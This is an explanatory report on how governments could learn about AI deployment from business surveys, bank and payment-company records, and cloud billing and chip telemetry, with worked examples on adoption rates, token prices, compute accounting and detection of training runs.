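# How governments could gain visibility into AI deployment through private data

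## What governments can see of AI use, and who holds the rest

A company deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) model when it makes the trained model available for people and other companies to use. Governments may want to know whether AI is displacing jobs, whether hospitals have come to depend on a single supplier, or whether somebody is using a model to prepare a cyberattack. Tests before a model's release answer these questions only in part, because the effects depend on where and how people use the model.

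Private companies hold most of the records that would show governments how AI is used. Payment firms know who buys AI services, cloud companies know how much computing power each customer rents, and the firms that run the models can log every request. Governments see little of this data and rely mainly on surveys. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should start asking companies for specific data, and maps which companies hold which data.

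### The trail of a single request

A hospital's patient-record software may be able to summarise a doctor's note even though the company that makes the software has no language model of its own. When the doctor requests a summary, the software sends the note to a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program makes requests of another. The company whose servers run the model is the model host. Some hosts developed the model themselves, while others run another firm's. Microsoft, for example, hosts a model from the French developer Mistral. The host may use machines from a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, usually as a cloud service. Hosts usually charge by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that a language model reads or writes.

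Each party keeps the records that its own business needs.

| Party | What it typically records | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company | Payer, payee, date and amount | What the software did |
| Compute provider | Customer account, machines rented, hours and region | The content of the work on those machines |
| Model host | An API log: account, time, model, number of tokens and sometimes the text | Who pressed the button, and what became of the answer |
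| Application maker | User accounts and usage telemetry, meaning automatic counts and categories of use; perhaps the notes and summaries | The effect on the patient |
| Hospital | The note, the summary, the doctor and the patient's later care | Anything that happens at other hospitals |

Bank and host records each show only part of this chain. The hospital pays the software company a subscription, and the hospital's bank can't tell that part of the money goes on AI. When the software company pays the host, a bank can recognise an AI supplier, but the payment doesn't identify the hospital. The host knows the software company's account but may never learn which hospital sent the note, unless the text reveals it. Only the hospital can notice that a summary left out an allergy.

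The host's log covers many customers, so it is valuable but sensitive. Stein and colleagues note that users and application makers often expect privacy from the host. Hosts may still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial reasons. Sometimes one company has several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and provides the application, so it holds most of the usage records itself.

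Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set by training) and run it on their own hardware. If the software company runs one on rented servers, it becomes the host. The compute provider still bills the company for the machines, but may not know that it is using them to summarise medical notes. If the hospital runs the model on its own computer, no outside company receives the request. Outsiders then have records of the computer's sale, the hospital's electricity use, and perhaps the download. The hospital may keep excellent logs, but a government would have to request them from each hospital separately. Stein and colleagues expect such hosts to be small and scattered, and their data to be hard to collect at scale.

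### Three kinds of information

The same paper sorts what governments might want to know into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which applications build on which models, and which industries and regions adopt them. Model hosts can usually supply it, for instance by reporting the volume of requests by industry code. Application usage information covers what people do with an application in its setting, such as the purpose of a request, the tools the application gives the model, or chat logs that users have agreed to share. Application makers usually hold this. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider effects on society. Outside observation is often a better source for this than company records, although companies can count the requests they refused and the accounts they closed.

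In the hospital's case, the host might report that health care customers had doubled their token use, and the software company might report that most of the increase came from summarising notes. Hospitals' reports of allergies missing from summaries would reveal a danger that neither figure shows, but without the usage figures nobody could tell whether ten such reports came from a thousand summaries or ten million. The paper's main proposal is to link these kinds of information to each other and then to a remedy. Stein and colleagues draw their precedents from drug regulation and transport accident investigation, where they judge monitoring to have been at least partly effective, but they offer no comparable test for AI.

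They note a drawback to almost every item they would collect. Request volumes by industry could show competitors where the market has gaps. People who knowingly share their chats are not a typical sample of users. A company that must report how much misuse it finds has a reason to find less, which is a problem with any scheme in which companies report on themselves.

### What the official business survey measures

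In the United States, the main official measure of AI use by firms is a questionnaire, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides them into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, reaching each firm every twelve weeks. Firms may decline to answer. The sample covers only businesses with employees and excludes farms, private households and public administration, so the survey does not measure the government's own use of AI.

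*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only around 10% of the firms surveyed, some 117,000 businesses, responded in the winter of 2025–26. The bureau weights the answers to correct for uneven response by state, sector and firm size, but not by AI use. If firms that use AI are more willing to fill in an online form than similar firms that don't, the estimate of AI use will be too high.

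The wording of the question has greatly affected measured use. From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks in "producing goods or services". A factory that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could fairly answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". Measured use was about 10% in the last readings under the old wording, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, and averaged about 18% in the first readings under the new one.

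The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, not to a rush of adoption within a few weeks. European data support this: among AI-using firms in the European Union, production accounts for about 21% of uses, against 35% for marketing and sales. Using the European pattern, the same analysis projected that 34% of US firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025, but the figure from the new question, asked months later, was about half that. One likely reason is that the European survey asks about eight named technologies separately, while the American one asks a single general question with a few examples. Both the 10% and 18% figures depend on the question asked, so 18% is not necessarily the true rate, nor 10% an error.

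The broader wording also meant that the bureau could no longer compare new results with earlier ones. A Census economist opposed the change for that reason, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, a payments company, favoured the change, and its own index of business spending gives a much higher figure. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that, by that index, more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026.

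Under the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the table of Census figures accompanying Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The question changed again on 19 October, when the bureau, because of an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term replaces AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The rate for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0%, so there is no visible break in the series. The new name may still have confused some respondents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% could not say whether they used it, up from 10–11% at the end of 2025, though nobody has established that the renaming caused the rise.

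AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. Willison's averages over six surveys to early October were 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. In the spring, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. Kent Applied's table shows 25.3% in the latest period for health care and social assistance, the hospital's sector.

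A government cannot learn from the regular questions how many notes those businesses summarise or whose model they use. The bureau occasionally adds a more detailed supplement, and in the winter of 2025–26 it asked about 15 business functions and about effects on staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% of firms reported AI-related cuts in employment.

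### Why workers report more AI use than firms do

Surveys of workers give far higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared the BTOS with two other surveys from late 2025: the Real-Time Population Survey of working-age adults and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to executives. The table adds one figure from the Census paper.

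| Survey | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms that use AI | 18% | Allen |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% | Allen |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% | Allen |

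Allen thinks the biggest reason is whether adoption is counted by firm or by worker. If an economy had 99 firms of ten workers each and one firm of 1,000, and only the large firm used AI, the adoption rate would be 1% of firms. Yet about half of all workers (1,000 of 1,990) would have an employer that uses AI. In the US, large firms are also the heaviest users of AI, and those with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

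Weighting closes only part of the gap. It raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below what the executives report. The figure from the executives' survey is also 69% when every firm counts equally, although the sample leans towards large firms. Much of the difference must therefore come from the questions and from who answers them. The Atlanta Fed offered executives seven categories, including robotics and data processing by machine learning, so a firm without a chatbot could count as a user. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel some pressure to report AI use.

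The person who fills in the Census form may not know whether colleagues use AI. The Census paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which employed 41% of workers. In the population survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly all workers at those firms used AI, which seems unlikely, though the population survey also covers government employees and others outside the Census sample. Allen doubts that unapproved use by staff still explains much of the gap, given how much use executives acknowledge.

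Estimates of AI use at work also depend on how often someone must use it to be counted. The population survey's question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). By May 2026 the share answering yes had reached 45.2%, but AI accounted for only 6.3% of working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The polling company Gallup also reports that nearly half of workers use AI, but it counts anyone who uses it a few times a year. The two surveys agree on daily use: each found 12% in autumn 2025, according to Allen and to Fortune (2026).

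### Two uses of data and five tests

Surveys of this kind serve statistical use, in which officials describe groups and never act against an identified person or firm. APDU (2026), an association of public data users, explains that Title 13 of the US Code requires the Census Bureau to keep personal information confidential. In supervisory use, officials check, investigate or sanction a particular person or firm. The same API log could serve either purpose. A labour economist needs only totals by industry and can work from a sample, while an investigator who suspects an account's user of planning an attack needs that account's records. A firm that expects a fine has reason to withhold data it might readily give a statistician.

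Data sources can be compared on five tests. One is timeliness, the delay between the use of AI and a government learning of it. The BTOS is fast. Willison notes that its results for the two weeks to 4 October came out on 22 October. Other official figures take much longer. In April 2026, the Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) announced figures on households' AI use collected the previous June. But even the BTOS stopped during the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, and it will never have data for three two-week periods.

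Coverage is the share of users and uses that a source covers, and relevance to risk is how much it reveals about possible harm. A source can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. The BTOS represents millions of businesses but cannot distinguish a hospital that uses AI to summarise notes from one that lets a model suggest doses. The text of requests would often show the difference, but it would do much worse on the fourth test, privacy, which is what the data expose about people and firms, and to whom.

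The last test is resistance to evasion, meaning how hard it is for someone with something to hide to stay out of the data. A few missing firms matter little to a statistician but may be the only ones a supervisor cares about, and a criminal group can avoid a voluntary survey by not responding. Company records are harder to avoid because the service comes with an account and a bill, but users can still hide by giving a false name, going through a reseller or running an open-weight model on a private machine.

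## Payment records: who buys AI and how much they spend

Several banks and payment companies now use their customers' payment records to produce statistics on AI. The Ramp AI Index, which is based on business spending, gives a much higher adoption rate than the Census survey. In 2026, the St. Louis Fed added 14 of the index's series to FRED, its free public database of economic data, according to the FRED Blog.

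### From a payment to a statistic

When a dental practice pays OpenAI $40 with a company card, the payment can count towards an AI adoption rate only if someone recognises OpenAI as an AI supplier. Banks do this with lists of names. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bank of America Institute, 2026) matched households' card payments and bank transfers against the names of AI companies. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (JPMorganChase, 2026) identified more than 500 AI tools that the bank's business customers had paid for.

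Measured AI spending depends on which suppliers count as AI companies. JPMorganChase includes a company if AI is a core part of its product or if it has invested substantially in AI, so its 2019 figures are largely spending on marketing software. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, a study of the heaviest spenders, used a much narrower list, mainly language model companies and AI infrastructure suppliers.

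The seller's name on a payment is enough to identify spending on AI when the seller is OpenAI, which sells little else, but not when it is Google, which also sells advertising and storage. Ramp's customers upload their receipts and invoices, and Ramp's software extracts the text of each line, which can distinguish an AI subscription from an advertising bill. A bank without that detail may have to use a broader category. The Bank of America Institute's *Small Business Checkpoint* (2026) reports that small firms' spending on "tech services" rose by more than 14% in the year to February, but the category combines AI with other software, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase was spending on AI.

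The next step is to assign the buyer to a sector. Card networks give every seller a category code, but these codes don't classify buyers such as the dental practice. Ramp uses a model to predict each customer's sector, and estimates the customer's size from internal and outside data on revenue and staff. A wrong headcount would distort the estimate of the practice's spending per employee.

Finally, Ramp counts the firms that made at least one AI payment in the month and divides by the total number of firms in the group. Each paying firm counts once, whether it paid $40 or $40,000. Read literally, this definition includes a firm with an annual licence only in the month it pays.

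### What the Ramp AI Index shows

Ramp sells software for managing company cards, bills and expenses, including a product for tracking AI costs, so it benefits from public attention to AI spending. However, its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, has recently written more about why that spending might disappoint investors. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, up from about 30,000 when Ramp launched it in 2025. This growth can change the measured adoption rate even if no firm changes its behaviour, because new customers may differ from old ones.

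In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's business customers paid for AI. The share was 65.7% among large businesses and 50.0% among small ones. The FRED Blog mistakenly describes the overall figure as a share of "all businesses".

Spending is far more uneven than adoption. Among firms that paid for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September, less than the price of one basic chatbot subscription. In the top 1% of paying firms, the median was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. The adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to how much AI an economy uses.

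The index is published quickly. Kharazian released the October figures on 11 November, showing that adoption had risen to 56.8% and median spending to $16.32 per employee. But the first figures can change a good deal as late transactions come in, especially for the small group at the top.

| Month (2026) | Top 1%, spending per employee, first figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | about $7,400 | $7,976 |
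| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,400 |

The later September figure is inferred from Kharazian's statement that October's $10,200 was 9% higher. September's median also seems to have come down, from $15.70 to $15.39.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending in the top group fell 9.7% from July to August, and offered falling prices and summer holidays as possible reasons. Ramp warned that the figure might change, and in its next table, August spending was 7% above July's. An official who had acted on the first figure would have responded to a decline that probably never happened.

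### Why Ramp's rate is more than double the Census rate

The Census survey for the two weeks to 4 October found that 24.6% of firms used AI, less than half of Ramp's figure for September. Ramp tracks payment rather than use, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that a company can use a free tool without paying, or pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open. The two measures also cover different periods, since Ramp looks for a payment at any time in a month and the Census Bureau asks about use in the last two weeks.

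Ramp long blamed the gap on the survey's old question about "producing goods or services". This explanation had some merit, because when the bureau tested the question, some respondents answered no and then described using AI in hiring or accounting. But when the bureau broadened the wording, its rate rose from about 10% to 18%, while Ramp's stood at 46.6%, so the new question closed only about eight of the 37 points between them.

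Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of firm that chooses Ramp. Ramp reports that software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers, but acknowledges that its customers are larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than most American firms. It publishes results by sector and size so researchers can apply their own weights.

An invented example shows how such reweighting works. A payments company has 100 customers, of which 60 are technology firms and 40 are other firms. If 80% of the technology firms and 30% of the others pay for AI, there are 48 + 12 = 60 adopters, and the company reports a rate of 60%. In the country as a whole, only 10% of firms are technology firms. The statistician keeps the two adoption rates but replaces the company's mix of firms with the country's:

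(0.10 × 80%) + (0.90 × 30%) = 8% + 27% = 35%

The calculation assumes that non-technology firms in the panel resemble those elsewhere. If construction firms that choose modern expense software are also more likely to buy AI, 30% is too high. If only 15% of non-technology firms in the country paid for AI, the true national rate would be 21.5%, but reweighting by sector would still give 35%.

Ramp's data seem to have this problem. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest rate in it. Even among small businesses on Ramp, 50.0% pay for AI, so weighting by size alone couldn't bring the total below 50%. The lowest of the seven sector rates in Ramp's table is 33.0%, for accommodation and food, so no weighting of those sectors could produce the Census Bureau's 24.6%. Finer groups, such as small restaurants, might have lower rates, but the difference seems to lie mainly within sectors and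 size groups, where weights of this kind can't correct it.

### Evidence from a larger bank

JPMorganChase's customers are a less select group. Its study followed 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts between 2019 and 2025 and found that 17.7% had paid for AI by the end of that period. According to the study, the Census figure was almost the same, at 17.8%.

The two figures match partly by coincidence. JPMorganChase counts a firm as an adopter permanently after one payment, whereas the Census question covers two weeks. The bank's sample also includes businesses without employees, which the Census survey leaves out. Among employers, the group closest to the Census sample, 26.1% had ever paid. The share paying in any one month must have been lower, since only 30% of the small firms that paid for generative AI in 2025 made 12 or more payments that year. A monthly rate below 26% is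 consistent with the Census figure but far below the 46.6% that Ramp reported for the same December.

The sector figures show the same pattern. In the information sector, 39.3% of Chase's small businesses had ever paid for AI by December, and the Census Bureau found 39.7% of firms using it the following spring. Ramp's rate for the sector in September was 79.9%. In construction, 8.9% of Chase's firms had ever paid for AI, while 43.2% of Ramp's paid in a single month. Nine months of growth could explain some of this nearly fivefold difference, but hardly all of it.

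The bank's data cover only small firms, and a business that pays for ChatGPT through another bank may look like a non-adopter. Still, two unrelated sources with different weaknesses show adoption among ordinary firms well below Ramp's level. Ramp's data are more useful for tracking change among early adopters and how much they spend.

JPMorganChase also found that median spending on AI can fall while adoption rises. The median small firm using AI spent about $80 a month on it in 2022 and $30 in 2025. Firms that had started early were spending more, but many newcomers with $20 to $30 subscriptions pulled the median down. Someone who saw only the median might have concluded that small businesses were losing interest in AI.

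### Separating price from volume

Spending is price multiplied by volume, so a spending figure alone doesn't show how much AI a firm uses. Ramp reported that the average price of a million tokens fell by 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. A firm that spent $1,150 in each of those months would have bought 1,000 million tokens in March and about 1,690 million in September. In general, the change in volume is the change in spending divided by the change in price:

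1 ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.69

Flat spending would therefore have meant a 69% rise in token volume, but spending has also been rising. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, Ramp's customers increased their token spending by 8.9% and their token volume by 37.1%, so the average price per token fell by about 21% in four weeks.

This average can fall because suppliers cut their list prices or because customers move to cheaper models. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and another costs 50 cents. If a firm switches from an equal split to using the cheaper model for three quarters of its tokens, its average price falls from $1.25 to about 88 cents, a drop of 30%, although neither model's price has changed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced price cuts, and some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

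The amount of work done per token also varies. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that AI services often improve quickly without a matching change in price, so standard price adjustments may understate how much more customers are getting. A rise in tokens could also mean that models are producing longer answers to the same questions. The 69% therefore measures activity, and economists would need other evidence to estimate output.

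A bank could not do this calculation from its own records, because a card payment of $1,150 doesn't show how many tokens were bought. Ramp gets token volumes from customers who connect its cost-tracking product to their accounts with AI suppliers. These customers are a separate sample, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes as leaning slightly more towards technology than the main index. The method also fails for flat-rate subscriptions, where a $20 payment could cover ten requests or several thousand.

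### Use that payments miss

Free use is the largest gap in payment records for individuals. Coyle and Poquiz cite estimates from May 2025 that ChatGPT had 15.5 million paying subscribers and 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% of users paid. The Bank of America Institute found that about 3% of its customer households paid for AI in early 2026, typically $20 a month. Yet 45% of American workers said in May that they used generative AI for their jobs. Free use also matters among small firms. Chase (2026) surveyed about 700 small business owners in July and reported that most were still testing AI without large paid commitments.

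Payment records can also miss AI that is built into other software. Coyle and Poquiz give the examples of Microsoft Office and Adobe Acrobat, which offices already bought before language models were added. Ramp found only 4.3% of its customers paying Google for AI in December 2025, but thinks more were using it, because many firms get Google's Gemini model with their ordinary office subscription. The hospital's subscription to its patient-record software hides AI spending in the same way. Some of this spending is becoming easier to find as more software companies charge for AI by usage. According to TechInformed, such charges made up 36% of the spending that Ramp could identify on AI features within other software, up from 24% a year earlier.

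Buying through an intermediary also hides which model a firm uses. Some firms use a routing platform, which gives them access to many companies' models through one account, so the payment record shows only the platform. Ramp found that 6.4% of the firms paying for AI used such platforms in August. It treats this as an upper limit on the share using open-weight models, since the platforms also offer closed models. Banks have the same problem with ordinary resellers unless someone can read the invoice.

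When employees pay for AI themselves, their spending appears in household data, if it is recorded at all. The Bank of America Institute excludes corporate cards from its household figures, so a nurse who uses a personal $20 AI subscription at work counts as a consumer, and the hospital may count as a non-adopter.

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware pays no model company, and it may have bought the hardware years ago for another purpose. If the firm instead rents graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, Ramp's spending reports may include the bill, since they cover such rentals. But the bill does not show which model the firm ran.

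All these gaps lower the measured rate, so Ramp argues that its index probably understates AI adoption. That is a fair conclusion about Ramp's own customers, but not about American business as a whole, because the mix of businesses that use Ramp raises the index, apparently by more than the gaps lower it.

Payment records also reveal little about how buyers use AI. In November Ramp began to divide AI spending by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify and customer service teams for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian suggests that the customer service teams may be running chatbots for customers, but can only guess, because knowing which department paid doesn't reveal what it used the AI for.

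### Whether payments can signal risk

Ramp has tried to measure how much AI works without human direction, a question that bears on risk. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian and Stevens, 2026) examines which days businesses use their tokens. Software agents that worked around the clock would use about a seventh of the week's tokens (14%) on a Sunday. Sunday's actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

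The pattern fits that conclusion, but it is also consistent with a good deal of autonomous work. An agent that answers customers' emails would be busiest on weekdays even if no employee supervised it. Sunday use could also have grown while its share fell. If total volume doubled over the period, Sunday's volume would have risen by about 29%. The figure also combines thousands of firms, so it could not reveal a few that left agents running all weekend.

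Misuse is harder still to detect from payments. If ten of a million paying customers were preparing a cyberattack with ordinary $20 subscriptions, their payments would look like everybody else's. Officials who examined the 1% who spent the most would have 10,000 customers to investigate, most of them probably software companies, and would miss all ten attackers. American banks already have to report suspicious transactions, but a $20 subscription wouldn't look suspicious. A careful attacker could also use somebody else's card or a free account.

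Payment records are more helpful once an investigator has identified a suspect. They can show which AI suppliers the suspect pays and when the payments began, and therefore which companies might hold the relevant logs. Very large payments may also justify an inquiry. If a new company with no known product suddenly spent millions on rented processors, an official might reasonably ask the compute provider about it, although the company could be a startup that had just raised money.

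Payment records show dependence on a supplier more directly than they show any other risk. In the four weeks to 23 October, Anthropic's share of token spending among the businesses in Ramp's token sample rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. A government could use similar figures by sector to judge how many firms an outage at one company would affect. In health care, it would have to trace payments through at least two steps, from the hospital to the software company and then to the model host. Officials could at least use the hospital's payments to identify which software companies to ask.

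## Cloud billing and usage records: how much computing is used, and by whom

When a company pays a compute provider $1 million, its bank can tell that the company probably rented machines. The provider has records of which machines the company rented, how many and for how long. An official with those records could estimate how many calculations the machines performed, and so roughly how much AI work they could have done.

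Cloud billing and usage records matter most when a firm like the hospital's software company runs an open-weight model on rented servers. Only that firm logs the requests, so the compute provider's records may be the only evidence another company holds, apart from the payment itself.

### What a compute provider records

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks do between governments and people who move money. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out what providers already know.

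| Type of record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours, region | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Group of linked machines | Power use, network traffic | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Some do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
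| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | No | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most reliable, because a customer who wants 1,000 chips has to request that many from the provider. Providers also know about a rental almost as soon as it begins, because they charge for some machines by the second and for others by the hour. They are less sure who the customer is, which is one reason the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks in 2024.

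Officials who want to know what AI is used for would most want the information in the last row, which providers deliberately avoid looking at. Providers normally access a customer's code or data only with permission, to keep their machines working, or when the law compels them. Some newer chips can isolate a customer's work and prove one fact about it, such as that the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues thought this promising, but nobody had fully validated it in commercial use when they wrote.

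### From machine hours to operations

An operation is a single calculation, usually a multiplication or an addition. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer's machines performed:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that:

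10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The bill shows the number of chips and the time billed, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. The bill doesn't show utilisation, so an official who wants a safe upper limit has to assume 100%, which raises the total to about 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

The provider can narrow the range by reading the counters on its chips, which record how many instructions they have carried out. Traffic to and from a chip's memory gives another estimate. Power is a poorer guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much undeclared work a power meter could rule out on Nvidia's A100 chip. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity.

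A chip's peak speed also varies, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. The A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones, so the total calculated from the same bill can double. Published estimates differ for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at the same utilisation over the same period, so Heim and colleagues seem to have assumed a lower peak.

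That difference could matter in law. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, until the White House rescinded the order in January 2025. A rule like this needs to specify the peak speed and utilisation as well as the threshold.

### From operations to tokens

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. The customer in the example could therefore have processed at most:

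3.1 × 10^25 ÷ 2 × 10^11 ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens

If a hospital note and its summary together take 2,000 tokens, the customer's 90 days of computing would be enough to summarize about 78 billion notes. The real number would be lower if the customer spent part of that time on training or experiments.

The limit also depends on the model, which the provider can't see. It would be ten times higher for a model a tenth of the size. A host can also save and reuse its work on text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, so it may charge its customers for more tokens than its chips processed.

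A limit on volume does not show what the computing was used for. Another customer could rent the same chips for the same 90 days to write fraudulent emails and receive an identical bill. Harm also does not require much computing. A 2,000-token answer from this model takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, which one of the 10,000 chips can perform in a second. A total that is useful for statistics could therefore include any number of dangerous answers without making them detectable.

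Heim and colleagues suggest that anonymised figures could show trends in AI development and who has access to large amounts of computing. Totals by industry could also show whether AI use was growing faster in health care than in retail, if officials knew each customer's industry and how much of its computing went on serving users.

### Telling training from inference

To measure deployment, an official has to separate training from inference (running a finished model). The simplest clue is the hardware, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network is more likely than others to be training a large model. Large training runs also tend to keep chips steadily busy, send data between them in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. A model that serves the public constantly exchanges data with its users.

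Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite 2022 research that distinguished between ten designs of AI workload with 95% accuracy. They warn that the researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could bring an innocent customer to a regulator's attention.

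Four studies from 2026 report better results. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. These readings don't directly reveal the customer's code or data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip and tested their software on language models that were new to it.

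*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. An inspector records the current that the declared work draws, and software then flags anything that looks different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead measures the power supply of a whole data centre to look for the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second.

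| Method | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip itself | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work mistaken for training |
| Probe on one chip | 930 recordings of five seconds each | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Probe on one chip, compared with declared work | 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of training flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
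| Meter on a data centre | Simulated power data only | At least 96% of undisguised training runs found, with 1% false alarms |

Accuracy generally fell, in some cases sharply, when the researchers disguised training as other work. Kimpson's method still worked against the disguises in the test, but only if the inspector's recording covered all the permitted work and contained no training. If some permitted work was missing from the recording, the alarm was on almost constantly during that work. If the recording included training, the system could miss later training without any warning.

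Small error rates can also produce many false accusations when few jobs are training. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training. Rahman and Tajdari's software detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. At those rates, it would flag 99 of the 100 training jobs and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three quarters of its 402 flags would be wrong. In the study, more than 97% of flags were right, but about 62% of the runs were training.

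A statistician can correct for such errors without knowing which flags are wrong:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (4.02% − 3.06%) ÷ (98.9% − 3.06%), or 1%, which is the true share. A supervisor cannot make this correction and would need to investigate all 402 customers. The correction depends on knowing the error rates precisely. If, on a real cloud, the software mistook 4% of ordinary jobs for training but the statistician still assumed 3.06%, the estimate would be about 2%, twice the true share.

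Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers first ask large customers what they intend to run, then use software to check the answers, and follow up on doubtful cases themselves. Software of this kind could not distinguish a hospital's inference from a fraudster's, because it identifies the type of calculation, not its subject.

More detailed measurement also carries a privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have recovered parts of AI models from physical signals and reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide up their work. A provider that kept only hourly totals would expose much less.

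### AI companies with their own data centres

Some of the largest users of computing never receive a cloud bill. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and other AI developers have close partnerships with the cloud companies that serve them. Heim and colleagues argue that a reporting rule should cover computing a company supplies to itself, so that a developer can't avoid reporting by claiming to have no customers.

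Such a company keeps many of the same technical records, because it has to maintain its machines and divide them among its teams. But nobody outside the company has a reason to check those records. When a customer rents chips, by contrast, the customer and the provider each have a record of the rental, and a government could compare the two.

The four classification studies matter here because cloud customers don't control the underlying machines, so a provider can generally trust readings from its own chips. A company that runs its own chips could alter the readings before a regulator received them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need tamper-resistant hardware. An inspector could avoid the problem by using a separate probe, but would need access to the building. So far, researchers have tested such a probe only on single chips.

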